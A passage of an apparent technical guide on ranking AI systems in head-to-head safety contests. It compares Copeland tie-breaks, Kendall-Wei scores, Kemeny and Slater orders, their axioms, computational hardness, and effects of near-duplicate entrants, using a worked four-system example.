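In the four-system example from the previous section, A beats B and D, B beats C and D, C beats A, and D beats C. Copeland's method gives A and B 2 points each and C and D 1 each, so A ties with B, and C ties with D below them. Sports leagues and chess tournaments often have to break such ties, and their tie-break rules give different results on this example.

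One way to break the ties is to use the head-to-head results between the tied systems. A beat B and D beat C, so the order is A, B, D, C. This works for any two tied systems if one beat the other. But if three tied systems beat each other in a cycle, their head-to-head results can't break the tie.

Chess organisers often use the Sonneborn-Berger score, which adds up the scores of the opponents a player beat, plus half the scores of those it drew with, because a win over a strong opponent should count for more. A beat B (2 points) and D (1 point), for a total of 3. B beat C and D (1 point each), for a total of 2. C beat only A, for a total of 2, and D beat only C, for a total of 1. The order is A, B, C, D, with C now above D.

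The margins can also be used only to break ties. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), for example, separates candidates with equal Copeland scores by Borda count, which amounts to adding up each system's margins. In the example, the totals are +18 percentage points for A, −30 for B, +30 for C and −18 for D, so A again precedes B and C precedes D. C has the highest total but stays third because the tie-break only reorders systems with equal Copeland scores.

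*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) proposes a simpler rule for choosing a winner among four or five candidates, which is to take the one with the smallest loss among those with the most wins. A and B each lost once, A by 84 points to C and B by 64 points to A, so B comes first even though A won 82% of their contests. When all the margins are different, this rule cannot end in a tie, but adding up margins can. For example, if A beat B by 10 points, lost to C by 20 and beat D by 30, while B beat C by 12 and D by 18, A and B would both have a total of +20.

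| Tie-break | A or B first? | C or D third? |
|---|---|---|
| Result between the tied systems | A | D |
| Scores of beaten opponents | A | C |
| Total margin | A | C |
| Smallest loss | B | not used |

All four tie-breaks are neutral, and each has a sensible rationale. An organiser who chose one after seeing the results could decide which system came first, so the contest rules should name the tie-break in advance.

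### Repeating the calculation

The Sonneborn-Berger score raises an obvious question. If a win over a strong opponent is worth more, why measure the opponent's strength by a plain count of wins? The statistician Maurice Kendall, extending work by T. H. Wei in the 1950s, proposed repeating the calculation. Each round replaces a system's number with the sum of the current numbers of the opponents it beat. For the four-system example, the numbers develop as follows:

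| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After two rounds | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After three rounds | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the total in the long run | 32% | 28% | 23% | 17% |

Stopping early would be arbitrary, because the ties come and go. But the shares settle down, and the final order is A, B, C, D. In the long run each system's number r satisfies

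λ · r(i) = sum of r(j) over all opponents j that i beat,

where λ is the same for every system, here about 1.4. D's only win was over C, so D's number is C's divided by 1.4, and D must finish below C even though it won 65% of their contests.

If the results divide into several blocks, systems below a cycle can get a share of zero. Nokhrin and Patrakeev solve this by calculating shares separately for each block and rescaling them so that higher blocks stay on top. They prove that every tournament has a ranking in which a system is placed higher when the opponents it beats have a greater combined rank.

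Used on its own rather than as a tie-break, the Kendall-Wei method can rank a system above one with more wins. Suppose that a fifth system, E, joins the example, loses to A and B, and beats C and D. E has two wins, including one over C, and C still has only one. The method nevertheless ranks C above E because C's win was over A, the leader.

These tie-breaks don't resolve a symmetric cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each system has one win, over an opponent with one win. The Sonneborn-Berger scores are all 1, and repeating the calculation doesn't change them. Adding up margins or comparing losses helps only if the three margins differ. The symmetry argument in the previous section means that no other neutral tie-break could do better. The Sonneborn-Berger and Kendall-Wei calculations also leave all systems tied whenever they have the same number of wins, even in larger tournaments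 without symmetry.

### Rubinstein's axioms

Why count wins at all, if doing so leaves so many ties? The economist Ariel Rubinstein gave a justification in 1980, for tournaments in which no pair is tied. As Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge*, summarise it, ranking by number of wins is the only method that meets three conditions:

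- *Anonymity.* This is neutrality under another name.
- *Positive responsiveness.* If one of a participant's losses becomes a win, it moves ahead of everyone with whom it was tied.
- *Independence of irrelevant matches.* The relative order of two participants does not depend on matches in which neither of them played.

The last condition is different from Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which any reasonable rule, including Copeland's method, violates when there is a cycle. Copeland's method meets Rubinstein's condition because, when the set of systems is fixed, C's and D's win counts depend only on matches that C or D played.

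Any tie-break based only on who beat whom must therefore violate one of the theorem's conditions or sometimes fail to produce a ranking. An alphabetical tie-break violates anonymity. Using the result between the tied systems fails to produce a ranking when three of them form a cycle. The Sonneborn-Berger score violates independence of irrelevant matches, because a match between two other systems can change the order of a tied pair. In the four-system example, C is above D because C's only win was over A, which has 2 points. If B had beaten A, A would have only 1 point, and C and D would be tied on the Sonneborn-Berger score too. The theorem doesn't cover tie-breaks that use margins, because Rubinstein considered only who won.

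The case for the axioms depends mainly on this last condition. An organiser who has to explain to C's developers why C finished third would probably prefer to point to C's own results. But the match between A and B is also evidence of how strong A is, and therefore of how impressive it was to beat A. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) finds the condition hard to dispute when everyone has played everyone once, but less suitable when some matches are missing or some pairs have met more often than others. For example, if some systems in a safety contest never faced the strongest attacker, a plain count of wins would favour them.

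Because Copeland's method looks only at each system's own record, its ranking can also contradict most of the results. For any strict order, either that order or its reverse contradicts at most half of the results, because every result agrees with exactly one of them. Nokhrin and Patrakeev prove that ranking by wins can contradict almost three quarters. In their examples, equal groups beat each other in a circle, so that every system has nearly the same number of wins. A few other matches then give some groups slightly more wins than others, and these matches determine the whole ranking. Few organisers will meet this worst case. In their construction, the ranking contradicts 47% of the results with 25 systems, and more than half only once there are 49.

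### Ignoring margins

Copeland's method uses only the winner of each pairing, which helps when the underlying scores are hard to compare. Lanctot and colleagues compared game-playing agents on 54 Atari games, each with its own scoring system. In one, a skiing game, all the scores were below −10,000. Nash averaging, a method from game theory that uses the scores themselves, would have ranked the agents on that game alone if the researchers had not rescaled the data. Methods that use only which agent did better on each game need no rescaling. They would also need none in a safety contest that measures leaked passwords in one scenario and insecure code in another. Copeland's method is also quick, since ten systems have only 45 pairings to check.

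Copeland's method also limits the harm a single distorted result can do. C gets one point for its 92% win over A, the same as it would for a 51% win. If C owed most of its successes against A to a mistake by the judge, A would lose at most one point as a result.

Copeland's method counts a 51% win as much as a 99% win. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) calls this a key drawback and proposes giving a system a full point only if its share of wins exceeds 50% by some fixed amount, with closer pairings counted as ties. The paper notes that this makes equal scores more likely.

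The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. In the four-system example, the Copeland scores change as follows:

| Share of contests needed for a win | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 60% | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| More than 64% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| More than 67% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| More than 70% | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

As the threshold rises, C's two losses become ties, while its 92% win over A still counts as a full win. C moves from joint third to first and B from joint first to last, even though the contest results are the same. An organiser who wants a threshold should therefore fix it before the contests, based for example on how large a difference in failure rates would matter to a buyer.

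## What order does Kemeny's method give, and is it unique?

Kemeny's method uses what Copeland's ignores, the size of each win. A Kemeny order contradicts the smallest total margin of head-to-head results. For a strict order π,

cost(π) = sum of margin(i over j) over all pairs in which i beat j but π places j above i,

and a Kemeny order is a strict order with the lowest cost. A tied pair adds nothing to the cost, whichever way round it stands. If the results contain no cycle and no tied pair, one order agrees with all of them and costs nothing, so it is the only Kemeny order.

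The mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed the method in 1959, defined it using rankings. He measured the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, and looked for the order with the smallest total distance to all the voters' rankings. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why this gives the same result as using margins. Suppose seven attackers rank the defenders, and five of them put A above B. An order that puts A above B disagrees with two attackers about this pair, while an order that puts B above A disagrees with five. The difference of three is A's margin in votes. Every order has at least two disagreements about this pair, so only the extra three can affect the choice. When defenders compete directly, each contest counts as a voter with an opinion about one pair.

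### Three systems in a circle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table gives the cost of each of the six possible orders for three sets of margins, which stand in the sequence A over B, B over C, C over A:

| Order | Results it overrules | Margins 20, 10, 4 | Margins 20, 4, 4 | Margins 10, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 10 | 4 | 10 |
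| B, C, A | A over B | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 30 | 24 | 20 |

With margins of 20, 10 and 4 points, the only Kemeny order is A, B, C. It contradicts C's 4-point win over A but agrees with the two larger wins.

With margins of 20, 4 and 4, Kemeny's method gives two orders. Both put A above B, but C comes last in one and first in the other. An organiser who published only one would be choosing C's position arbitrarily.

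When the margins in a three-system cycle are equal, Kemeny's method gives three tied orders. Each system comes first in one of them, second in another and last in the third. The symmetry argument in an earlier section implies that no neutral rule could choose among them.

Kemeny's method breaks a cycle of three systems by going against the result with the smallest margin. The Kemeny order is therefore unique if one margin is smaller than both of the others, even if those two are equal.

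### The most likely true order, if there is one

Kemeny's method also has a statistical argument behind it. As Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, the economist Peyton Young showed that the Kemeny order is the ranking most likely to be the true one in a model of Condorcet's, where voters try to perceive a true ranking but make mistakes.

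Applied to a safety contest, the model has three assumptions. A true order of the systems exists. In every contest the better of the two systems wins with the same probability p, which is more than 50%. The contests are independent of each other. If an order agrees with a of the N contests, the probability of the observed results under that order is

p^a × (1 − p)^(N − a).

Because p exceeds 1 − p, this probability is highest for the order that agrees with the most contests, so we can find that order without knowing p. When all pairs have met equally often, the same order also overrules the least margin.

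Suppose each pair has met 200 times and the margins are 20, 10 and 4 points, so A has beaten B by 120 to 80, B has beaten C by 110 to 90, and C has beaten A by 104 to 96. The order A, B, C agrees with 326 of the 600 contests. The next-best order, C, A, B, agrees with 314. At the best-fitting value of p, 54.3%, the 12 extra contests make A, B, C about eight times as likely as C, A, B.

In a safety contest, independence fails if an attacker keeps repeating one successful attack, since 200 such contests contain little more evidence than one. If this repetition affects all pairs equally, the best order stays the same but deserves less confidence. If it affects some pairs more than others, the margins of the more affected pairs count for too much. Assuming a single p for every pair is even less realistic, because it implies that the best system beats the worst no more often than it beats the second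 best. In the four-system example from the earlier sections, the winners' shares range from 55% to 92%.

A real cycle contradicts the first assumption. If C truly has the advantage over A, A over B, and B over C, there is no true order. Under the model, C's win over A can then only be bad luck for A. More data does not correct this. With the same percentages and 2,000 contests per pair, A, B, C would be about a billion times as likely as C, A, B, but only because the calculation compares six orders that are all false. The Kemeny order still overrules the least evidence, so an organiser can defend it as a compromise, but it is no longer an estimate of a true order.

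Liu and colleagues study a close relative of Kemeny's method that replaces the single p with a separate probability for each pair, estimated from that pair's contests. The likelihood of an order is then the product of the shares of contests that each system won against each system below it, which is the probability that every result would agree with the order if each pair met once more. For the four-system example, the best order by this measure is C, A, B, D, with a probability of 3.8%, compared with 1.0% for A, B, D, C. This is equivalent to weighting each result by its log-odds, which gives very lopsided results more weight than their margins do and can change the order. Suppose C had won 96% of its contests against A, while B and D had won 76% and 72% of theirs against C. The Kemeny order would be A, B, D, C, because the margin of C's win (92 points) would be smaller than the combined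 margins of its two losses (52 + 44 = 96 points). By log-odds, C's win would weigh 3.2 and its two losses 2.1 together, so C would come first.

### When two orders tie

Two orders tie under Kemeny's method only if the margins of the pairs they rank differently cancel exactly, as the two 4s do in the circle with margins of 20, 4 and 4. In a larger field, one margin might equal the sum of two others. Ties would practically never occur if margins could take any value, but contests produce whole numbers of wins, so how often ties occur depends on how many contests the organisers hold.

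If system A has a 60% chance of beating B, B has a 60% chance of beating C, and C has a 60% chance of beating A, then with 20 contests per pair, about 30% of the cycles that appear in the results have more than one Kemeny order. The share falls to about 6% with 200 contests per pair and about 2% with 2,000.

In an indirect contest, whether a cycle can have a unique Kemeny order depends on the number of attackers, which is usually small. An attacker with a consistent ranking of three defenders can agree with at most two of the three results in a cycle. Five attackers can therefore cast at most 10 votes in favour of the three results, and each result needs at least three votes to be a win. The wins must then be either three by 3–2, or two by 3–2 and one by 4–1, so at least two share the smallest margin. In a contest with five attackers, like the Nova challenge, a cycle of three defenders with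 no others in their block therefore cannot have a unique Kemeny order, unless some attacker had the same success against two of them. Without such ties, a unique order requires at least seven attackers, with splits of 4–3, 5–2 and 5–2.

By the same counting, if more than two thirds of the attackers agree on every pair, there can be no cycle and the Kemeny order is unique (Madarasi, 2026, *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*). *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) mentions another sufficient condition, that the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. For attackers' rankings to be single-peaked, the defenders would have to fit on a line, perhaps from most cautious to most permissive. Each attacker would find one defender hardest to break and, on each side of it, would find the defenders easier to break the further away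 they were.

Tied pairs can also make orders tie, even without a cycle. Madarasi points out that with only two attackers, the Kemeny orders are all those consistent with what the two agree on. If the attackers disagree about every pair of ten defenders, all 3.6 million orders are equally good.

In *Ordinal measurement, preference aggregation and interlaboratory comparisons*, Muravyov (2013) generated 3,600 sets of random rankings, each with 4 to 15 rankings of 10, 15 or 20 items, and listed every Kemeny order for each set. Most sets had between 2 and 100. About 5% had far more, some over a million, and the largest number was 11,279,826, for four rankings of 20 items. One set with 447,614 Kemeny orders contained no cycle. Muravyov chose random rankings as a worst case, and attackers that face the same defenders will probably agree more than random rankings do. Still, an organiser with four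 attackers and many defenders should expect many Kemeny orders.

### Counting results instead of margins

In 1961, Patrick Slater proposed ignoring the margins of victory and choosing an order that contradicts the fewest results. Such an order is called a Slater order. Madarasi shows that it coincides with the Kemeny order whenever all margins are equal.

In the four-system example, the Slater order is A, B, D, C, which overrules only C's win over A. The Kemeny order is C, A, B, D, which overrules B's and D's wins over C, but their margins total only 54 points, against 84 for C's win over A. Such disagreements are common. Liu and colleagues generated random matrices of the same mathematical type as the example and found that the order with the fewest overruled results was not the best by log-odds in 14.7% of cases with four items and 63.6% with 32.

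Slater's rule produces many more ties than Kemeny's, since all its costs are small whole numbers. It still produces fewer than Copeland's:

| Tournaments | Four systems | Five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 64 | 1,024 |
| Without a symmetry | 48 | 840 |
| With a unique Slater order | 48 | 600 |
| With all Copeland scores different | 24 | 120 |

For four systems, Slater's rule gives a single order whenever any neutral rule can. In the other 16 tournaments, a symmetry prevents any neutral rule from giving a single order, and Slater's rule gives three.

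Suppose that A, B, C and D each beat every system after them in that order, and that a fifth system, E, beats A and B but loses to C and D. This tournament has no symmetry, but it has two Slater orders: A, B, C, D, E and E, A, B, C, D. Each overrules two results, the fewest possible. E is therefore ranked either first or last, and putting it between B and C would overrule all four of its results. If margins were counted, E would come first if its two wins were larger in total than its two losses, and last if they were smaller, as long as the other results were clear enough to keep A, B, C and D in order. A small change in E's four results could then move it from one end of the ranking to the other.

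### Young and Levenglick's axioms

Kemeny's method adds up margins, but one could ask why it doesn't add up their squares instead. Kemeny left a similar question open. He defined a distance between rankings and suggested two kinds of consensus: the order with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings (the median) and the order with the smallest total of squared distances (the mean). The median is now called Kemeny's method. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977; journal version 1978), Young and Levenglick point out that the median always puts a Condorcet winner first, while the mean may not.

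They also prove that Kemeny's method is the only one with three properties. In their proof, a method returns a set of best orders, usually with one member, so ties need no special handling.

- *Neutrality.* The method treats all systems alike.
- *The Condorcet property.* If i beat j, no best order places j directly above i. If i and j tied and stand next to each other in a best order, swapping them gives another best order.
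- *Consistency.* If two separate groups of voters have at least one best order in common, the best orders for both groups together are exactly the ones they have in common.

In a Kemeny order, every system must have beaten or tied with the one directly below it. If it had lost, swapping the two would reduce the order's total disagreement with the contest results, because swapping neighbours changes only their position relative to each other. Readers can use this as a quick partial check on a published Kemeny order. It also means that a Kemeny order keeps the blocks from the previous section in the right sequence and puts any Condorcet winner at the top, so Kemeny's method has the Condorcet property.

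The method is consistent because the disagreement between an order and each group's results adds up. An order with the least disagreement in both groups also has the least in total, and any other order that matches this total must also have the least in each group. In a safety contest, the groups could be two sets of attackers or two sets of scenarios with the same number of contests. If A, B, C is the only best order for each half of the data, it is also the only best order for the whole. The theorem concerns voters with rankings, but in their proof Young and Levenglick show that a method with these properties depends only on the margins, and they extend it to any table of margins that are fractions, so the argument also applies to direct contests.

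This consistency applies to whole orders. A similar condition for winners would require that, if two groups agree on who comes first, the combined data give the same winner. Kemeny's method fails it:

| | First half | Second half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of A over B | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Margin of B over C | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Margin of C over A | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Kemeny order | A, B, C | A, C, B | C, A, B |

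A comes first in each half, but C comes first overall. The two halves have different Kemeny orders, so Young and Levenglick's condition does not apply here. An organiser may still find this result hard to explain to A's developers.

Any other method that always picks a Condorcet winner would face the same complaint. C narrowly beats both A and B in the combined data, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick prove that no such method can be consistent in its choice of winners. Only methods that give points for each place in a voter's ranking, such as the Borda count, can be. Lanctot and colleagues call this condition population consistency in their 2023 comparison of voting rules for AI agents, and they list Kemeny's method as failing it. They advise evaluators to decide openly whether they value picking Condorcet winners or population consistency more, and they favour a method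 that keeps both by returning probabilities instead of a fixed winner.

The axioms make a good case for Kemeny's method if the organiser needs a complete order, but a weaker one if the organiser mainly needs a winner. The consistency property that singles out the method applies to complete orders and does not extend to the choice of winner alone.

### Hard in theory

For n systems there are n! possible orders. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989) that finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of n, and such a method could be adapted to solve thousands of other problems for which researchers have sought fast methods for decades without success.

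Finding a Kemeny ranking can be hard even with few voters. Researchers had known since 2001 that the problem is hard with four rankings, but the case of three stayed open until July 2026, when Peters showed that it is hard too. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in roughly four hours, starting from its own earlier proof for five rankings. Peters then simplified the argument with the help of AI models and had it checked in the proof language Lean. Madarasi independently proved the same result that month. An indirect contest with only three attackers can therefore be hard to rank if it has enough defenders.

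Checking whether an order is a Kemeny order is also hard, as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) showed in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*. Anyone can show that an order is wrong by presenting one with less total disagreement, but there is no known short proof that an order is the best. Madarasi shows that checking whether an order is the only Kemeny order is equally hard, even with three rankings.

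These theorems describe how the worst-case computation grows as the number of candidates becomes very large. Peters's construction turns even a network of seven points into an election with more than 170 million candidates. No safety contest has anywhere near that many, but the problem could become hard with fewer, since the proof uses such large numbers for convenience.

### Finding the order subset by subset

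For contests of ordinary size, a standard exact method finds the best order for small sets of systems, then builds up to larger sets. This works because placing D below A, B and C adds the same amount of disagreement with the contest results whatever the order of those three. Once the best order of A, B and C is known, the method can discard the other five orders.

The margins in the four-system example are 64 points for A over B, 84 for C over A, 38 for A over D, 24 for B over C, 10 for B over D and 30 for D over C. The method works as follows:

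1. Put the winner of each pair first. All six pairs then cost 0.
2. For each set of three, try each system in last place. Its cost there is the best cost of the other two plus its margins over any of them that it beat. For A, B and C, putting A last costs 64, B last costs 24 and C last costs 84, so the best order is C, A, B at 24. For A, C and D, the costs are 38, 84 and 30, so the best order is C, A, D at 30. The other two sets contain no cycle, and A, B, D and B, D, C cost 0.
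3. Do the same for all four systems, using the results for the sets of three.

The last step looks like this:

| Last place | Best order of the other three | Its cost | Margins of the last system over them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C, A, B | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| B | C, A, D | 30 | 24 + 10 | 64 |
| C | A, B, D | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| A | B, D, C | 0 | 64 + 38 | 102 |

Kemeny's method gives the order C, A, B, D, which overrules 54 of the 250 points of margin. Every other order overrules more, so the Kemeny order is unique.

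With four systems this saves little work, since there are only 24 orders. With 18 systems there are about 6.4 quadrillion orders but only 262,144 subsets. Liu and colleagues timed the same steps on log-odds, and they took 57 microseconds for six items and 0.442 seconds for 18 on one processor thread. Each further system slightly more than doubles the time and also doubles the memory needed, so 25 systems should take a little over a minute. If the results divide into blocks, the organiser can rank each block separately, and whether the method is practical then depends only on the size of the largest block. Muravyov considers other exact methods practical up to somewhere between 30 and 50 items. So the hardness theorems are no reason to avoid Kemeny's method in a contest with ten or twenty systems.

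### Listing every best order

A program may return one Kemeny order without reporting that others exist. Many programs break such ties arbitrarily by keeping the first order they find, which may depend on how the organiser listed the systems.

The subset method can list all the best orders if it records every choice that ties for the lowest penalty at each step. Muravyov's algorithm uses branch and bound instead. It builds orders from the top and drops a partial order as soon as its penalty exceeds that of the best complete order so far. In the four-system example, putting C first overrules its losses to B and D, for a penalty of 54, and the others can follow in the order A, B, D without adding to it. Putting A first gives a penalty of at least 84 and B first at least 64, so the algorithm can drop both at once. Putting D first gives only 48, but every choice for second place raises the penalty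 to 72 or more, so C, A, B, D is the only best order.

A complete list of the best orders is useless if there are millions of them. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* proposes algorithms that let the user choose how many to list. An organiser can also include orders that are nearly as good by setting the limit on the Kemeny score slightly above the minimum. In the example, a limit of 75 points would give three orders: C, A, B, D (54 points); C, A, D, B (64); and D, C, A, B (72).

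### Measuring the lead, pair by pair

In the example, the gap between the best order (C, A, B, D) and the runner-up is 10 points. If each pair met 200 times, reversing the result of one contest would change one margin by one point, so reversing fewer than ten of the 1,200 contests could not displace the best order.

The organiser can find the runner-up without listing all the orders. Any other order must reverse at least one pair of neighbours in the best order, because an order that kept C above A, A above B, and B above D would be the same order. The organiser can therefore take each pair of neighbours in turn, force it the other way round, and find the best order that meets this condition. The best of these orders is the runner-up. To force D above C in the subset method, for example, one skips every step that would put D last in a set containing C. For n systems, finding the runner-up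 takes n − 1 extra runs.

Doing the same for all pairs, and not just for neighbours, gives more information than the single gap:

| Placement in the best order | Best order with the pair reversed | Its cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | B, C, A, D | 94 | 40 |
| C above A | A, B, D, C | 84 | 30 |
| C above B | A, B, D, C | 84 | 30 |
| C above D | D, C, A, B | 72 | 18 |
| A above D | D, C, A, B | 72 | 18 |
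| B above D | C, A, D, B | 64 | 10 |

Reversing a pair in the order can add more or less to the total than the pair's margin. B beat C by 24 points, but placing B above C would add 30, because the order would then have to go against C's win over A or A's win over B. A beat D by 38 points, but reversing that pair would add only 18, because D could move to the top, where the order would agree with its win over C. An organiser who looked only at the contests between A and D would overestimate how secure A's place above D is.

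The gap between the best order and the runner-up can also be smaller than every margin between neighbours. In the circle with margins of 20, 10 and 4, the best order is A, B, C, whose neighbouring pairs have margins of 20 and 10. The runner-up, C, A, B, is only 6 points behind, because moving C from last place to first loses B's 10-point win over C but regains C's 4-point win over A.

When there is more than one Kemeny order, the same test shows which placements they all share. If reversing a placement adds to the total margin overruled, that placement holds in every Kemeny order. If reversing it adds nothing, some Kemeny orders reverse it and others don't. With margins of 20, 4 and 4, placing B above A would add 16 points, so A is above B in both Kemeny orders. Placing C above A or B adds nothing, and C can go either above both or below both.

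## What happens when Copeland and Kemeny disagree?

If the results contain no cycle and no tied pair, Copeland's and Kemeny's methods give the same order. In a cycle of three systems, Copeland's method ties all three and Kemeny's uses the margins to separate them, so the second ranking only adds detail to the first. With four or more systems, the two methods can contradict each other outright, as they do in the four-system example:

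| Method | Figures | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A 2, B 2, C 1, D 1 | A and B tied, then C and D tied |
| Copeland, with ties broken head to head | A beat B, D beat C | A, B, D, C |
| Kemeny | overrules 54 of 250 points of margin | C, A, B, D |
| Average win rate | A 53%, B 45%, C 55%, D 47% | C, A, D, B |

C is last in the second row and first in the third. B ties for first on Copeland scores but has the worst average, because it won two pairings narrowly (62% and 55%) and lost the third heavily (18%).

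### One lopsided win

The contradiction comes from a single result, C's 92% win over A. Overruling it would cost 84 points, while overruling B's and D's wins over C costs only 54. If C had beaten A less heavily, the orders would have been these:

| C's share against A | Copeland, with tie-break | Kemeny | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | A, B, D, C | C, A, B, D | C, A, D, B |
| 80% | A, B, D, C | C, A, B, D | A, C, D, B |
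| 70% | A, B, D, C | A, B, D, C | A, C, D, B |
| 60% | A, B, D, C | A, B, D, C | A, D, B, C |

The Kemeny order changes when C wins 77% of its contests against A, a margin of 54 points. C is last just below that share and first just above it. Copeland's ranking stays the same as long as C wins more than half of these contests. C's average changes gradually with the share and is the highest only when the share is above 89%.

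With four systems and no tied pairs, the two methods contradict each other only when one margin is larger than the sum of two others. If all the margins are similar, Kemeny's method only breaks Copeland's ties.

### Should a safety contest reward it?

C's 84-point win over A is strong evidence against A but much weaker evidence that C is safe, since B and D both beat C. Kemeny's method puts C above B only because it puts C above A and A above B. This reasoning assumes that the systems have a single true order, and the cycle is a reason to doubt that they do.

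A better argument for C is that its two losses were moderate, by 24 and 30 points, while D's worst loss was by 38, B's by 64 and A's by 84. An evaluator who mainly fears a system that some opponent can almost always break has good reason to put C first. But the same evaluator would put A last, whereas Copeland's method puts A joint first and Kemeny's puts it second.

How C won also matters. If C kept repeating one successful attack, its 92% reflects a single weakness in A. Without something like the Nova challenge's diversity correction, an organiser should hesitate to award first place based on one margin.

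Margins this extreme cannot form a cycle in an indirect contest. An attacker with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three results in a cycle, so the three margins can total at most 100 points. In the cycle of A, B and C, they total 172. Halving every margin in the example would bring the total within the limit without changing the order either method gives. A large margin is also easier to interpret in an indirect contest, because it means that most of the attackers, rather than just one opponent, had less success against the same defender.

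### How often direction and size point to different orders

Liu and colleagues used 2,000 random matrices for each of six sizes. The share in which counting results and weighing them favoured different orders rose steadily with the number of systems, from 14.7% with four to 35.5% with ten and 63.6% with 32.

These matrices belong to a special class. Each system has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds of i beating j are

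x(i) · y(j) − y(i) · x(j).

In the four-system example, A has the numbers 4 and −3 and B has 1 and 3, so the log-odds of A beating B are 4 × 3 − (−3) × 1 = 15. This version of the example divides that by ten, and log-odds of 1.5 give A an 82% chance of beating B. Liu and colleagues drew the numbers at random from a bell curve, which makes cycles almost unavoidable. In another of their simulations with this class of matrices, 99.88% of the 14-system matrices contained a cycle. Real systems that differ in overall strength should produce fewer cycles.

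The percentages also compare Slater's rule with the log-odds variant of Kemeny's method, rather than Copeland with Kemeny directly. They suggest that when cycles are very common, rankings based only on who won often differ from rankings that also use the margins, and that this happens more often as the number of competitors grows. They are not an estimate of how often the rankings would differ in safety contests.

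In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested Copeland's method itself on real data. They took published scores that language models, acting as judges, had given to other models' answers, and formed 3,600 small contests, each with seven models of similar ability, five questions and one judge. In the 1,249 contests with a cycle of three, Copeland's order overruled on average about 3.5 percentage points more of the total log-odds than the best possible order did. Ranking by each model's total log-odds, a version of the Borda count, overruled about 4.9 points more than the best order. Of the five standard methods they tested on the full data, Copeland's came closest to the best order in these contests, even though it ignores the size of every win. However, with only five questions per contest, many of the wins must have been close to chance.

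### Near-copies of one system

Developers often have several versions of a model, and nothing stops them from entering two. Suppose that A beat B by 10 points, B beat C by 20 and C beat A by 16. Then a second version of B, called B2, enters, ties with B and has the same results as B against the others:

| | Before B2 enters | After B2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland scores | A 1, B 1, C 1 | A 2, B 1.5, B2 1.5, C 1 |
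| Result that Kemeny's method overrules | A over B (10 points) | C over A (16 points) |
| Kemeny order | B, C, A | A, then B and B2 in either order, then C |

Before B2 is added, the way to break the cycle that overrules the fewest points is to overrule A's win over B. Afterwards, that would mean overruling two such wins, for a total of 20 points, and overruling C's win over A takes fewer. A therefore moves from last place to first in the Kemeny order. On Copeland scores, it moves from a three-way tie to sole first place. Its results against B and C are unchanged.

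Entering a copy of a system helps the system that beats the original. If B's weights are public, A's developer could enter a slightly altered B to improve A's ranking. Ranking by average win rate only partly protects against this. In this example, B keeps the best average win rate, but A overtakes C.

Some other voting rules, such as ranked pairs and Schulze's method, are immune to exact copies, which every voter ranks next to each other. In practice, similar candidates are rarely exact copies. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how far two candidates are from being copies by the share of voters who rank somebody else between them. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, even the immune rules can fail at any share above zero. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberating groups, however, removing one of two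 similar candidates changed the winner less often the more alike they were, especially under the rules immune to exact copies.

Organisers of indirect contests can also use Delemazure's measure as a simple check for near-duplicate entries. With ten defenders, the average across all pairs is always 80%, meaning that two defenders have another between them in 80% of the attackers' rankings. If the figure for two entries from the same developer is 10%, the organiser could reasonably count them as one.

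### New entrants

Under either method, adding a system can change the order of the others, but the possible changes differ. Under Copeland's method, a new system adds at most one point to any existing score. If no head-to-head contest is tied, all scores are whole numbers, so one new system can create or break a tie but cannot reverse the order of two systems with different scores. If it ties them, a tie-break might still reverse their order.

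Kemeny's method has no such limit. When A joins B, C and D in the example, C moves from last place to first in the Kemeny order, passing B and D even though both beat it. On Copeland scores, C only ties with D and stays behind B.

Under either method, an entrant that beats everyone or loses to everyone does not affect the order of the others. A developer therefore gains nothing by entering a few very weak systems, as long as every other entrant has to play them.

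The same complaint applies to average win rates. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the language-model benchmark HELM Capabilities used mean scores instead of mean win rates in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with.

### Missing pairs and unequal numbers of contests

So far, every pair of systems has met. Public leaderboards for language models often lack most of the pairings, and *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to using methods from voting theory. Safety contests are small enough for every pair to meet, but a pairing may still be missing if a system breaks down or a developer withdraws from a match.

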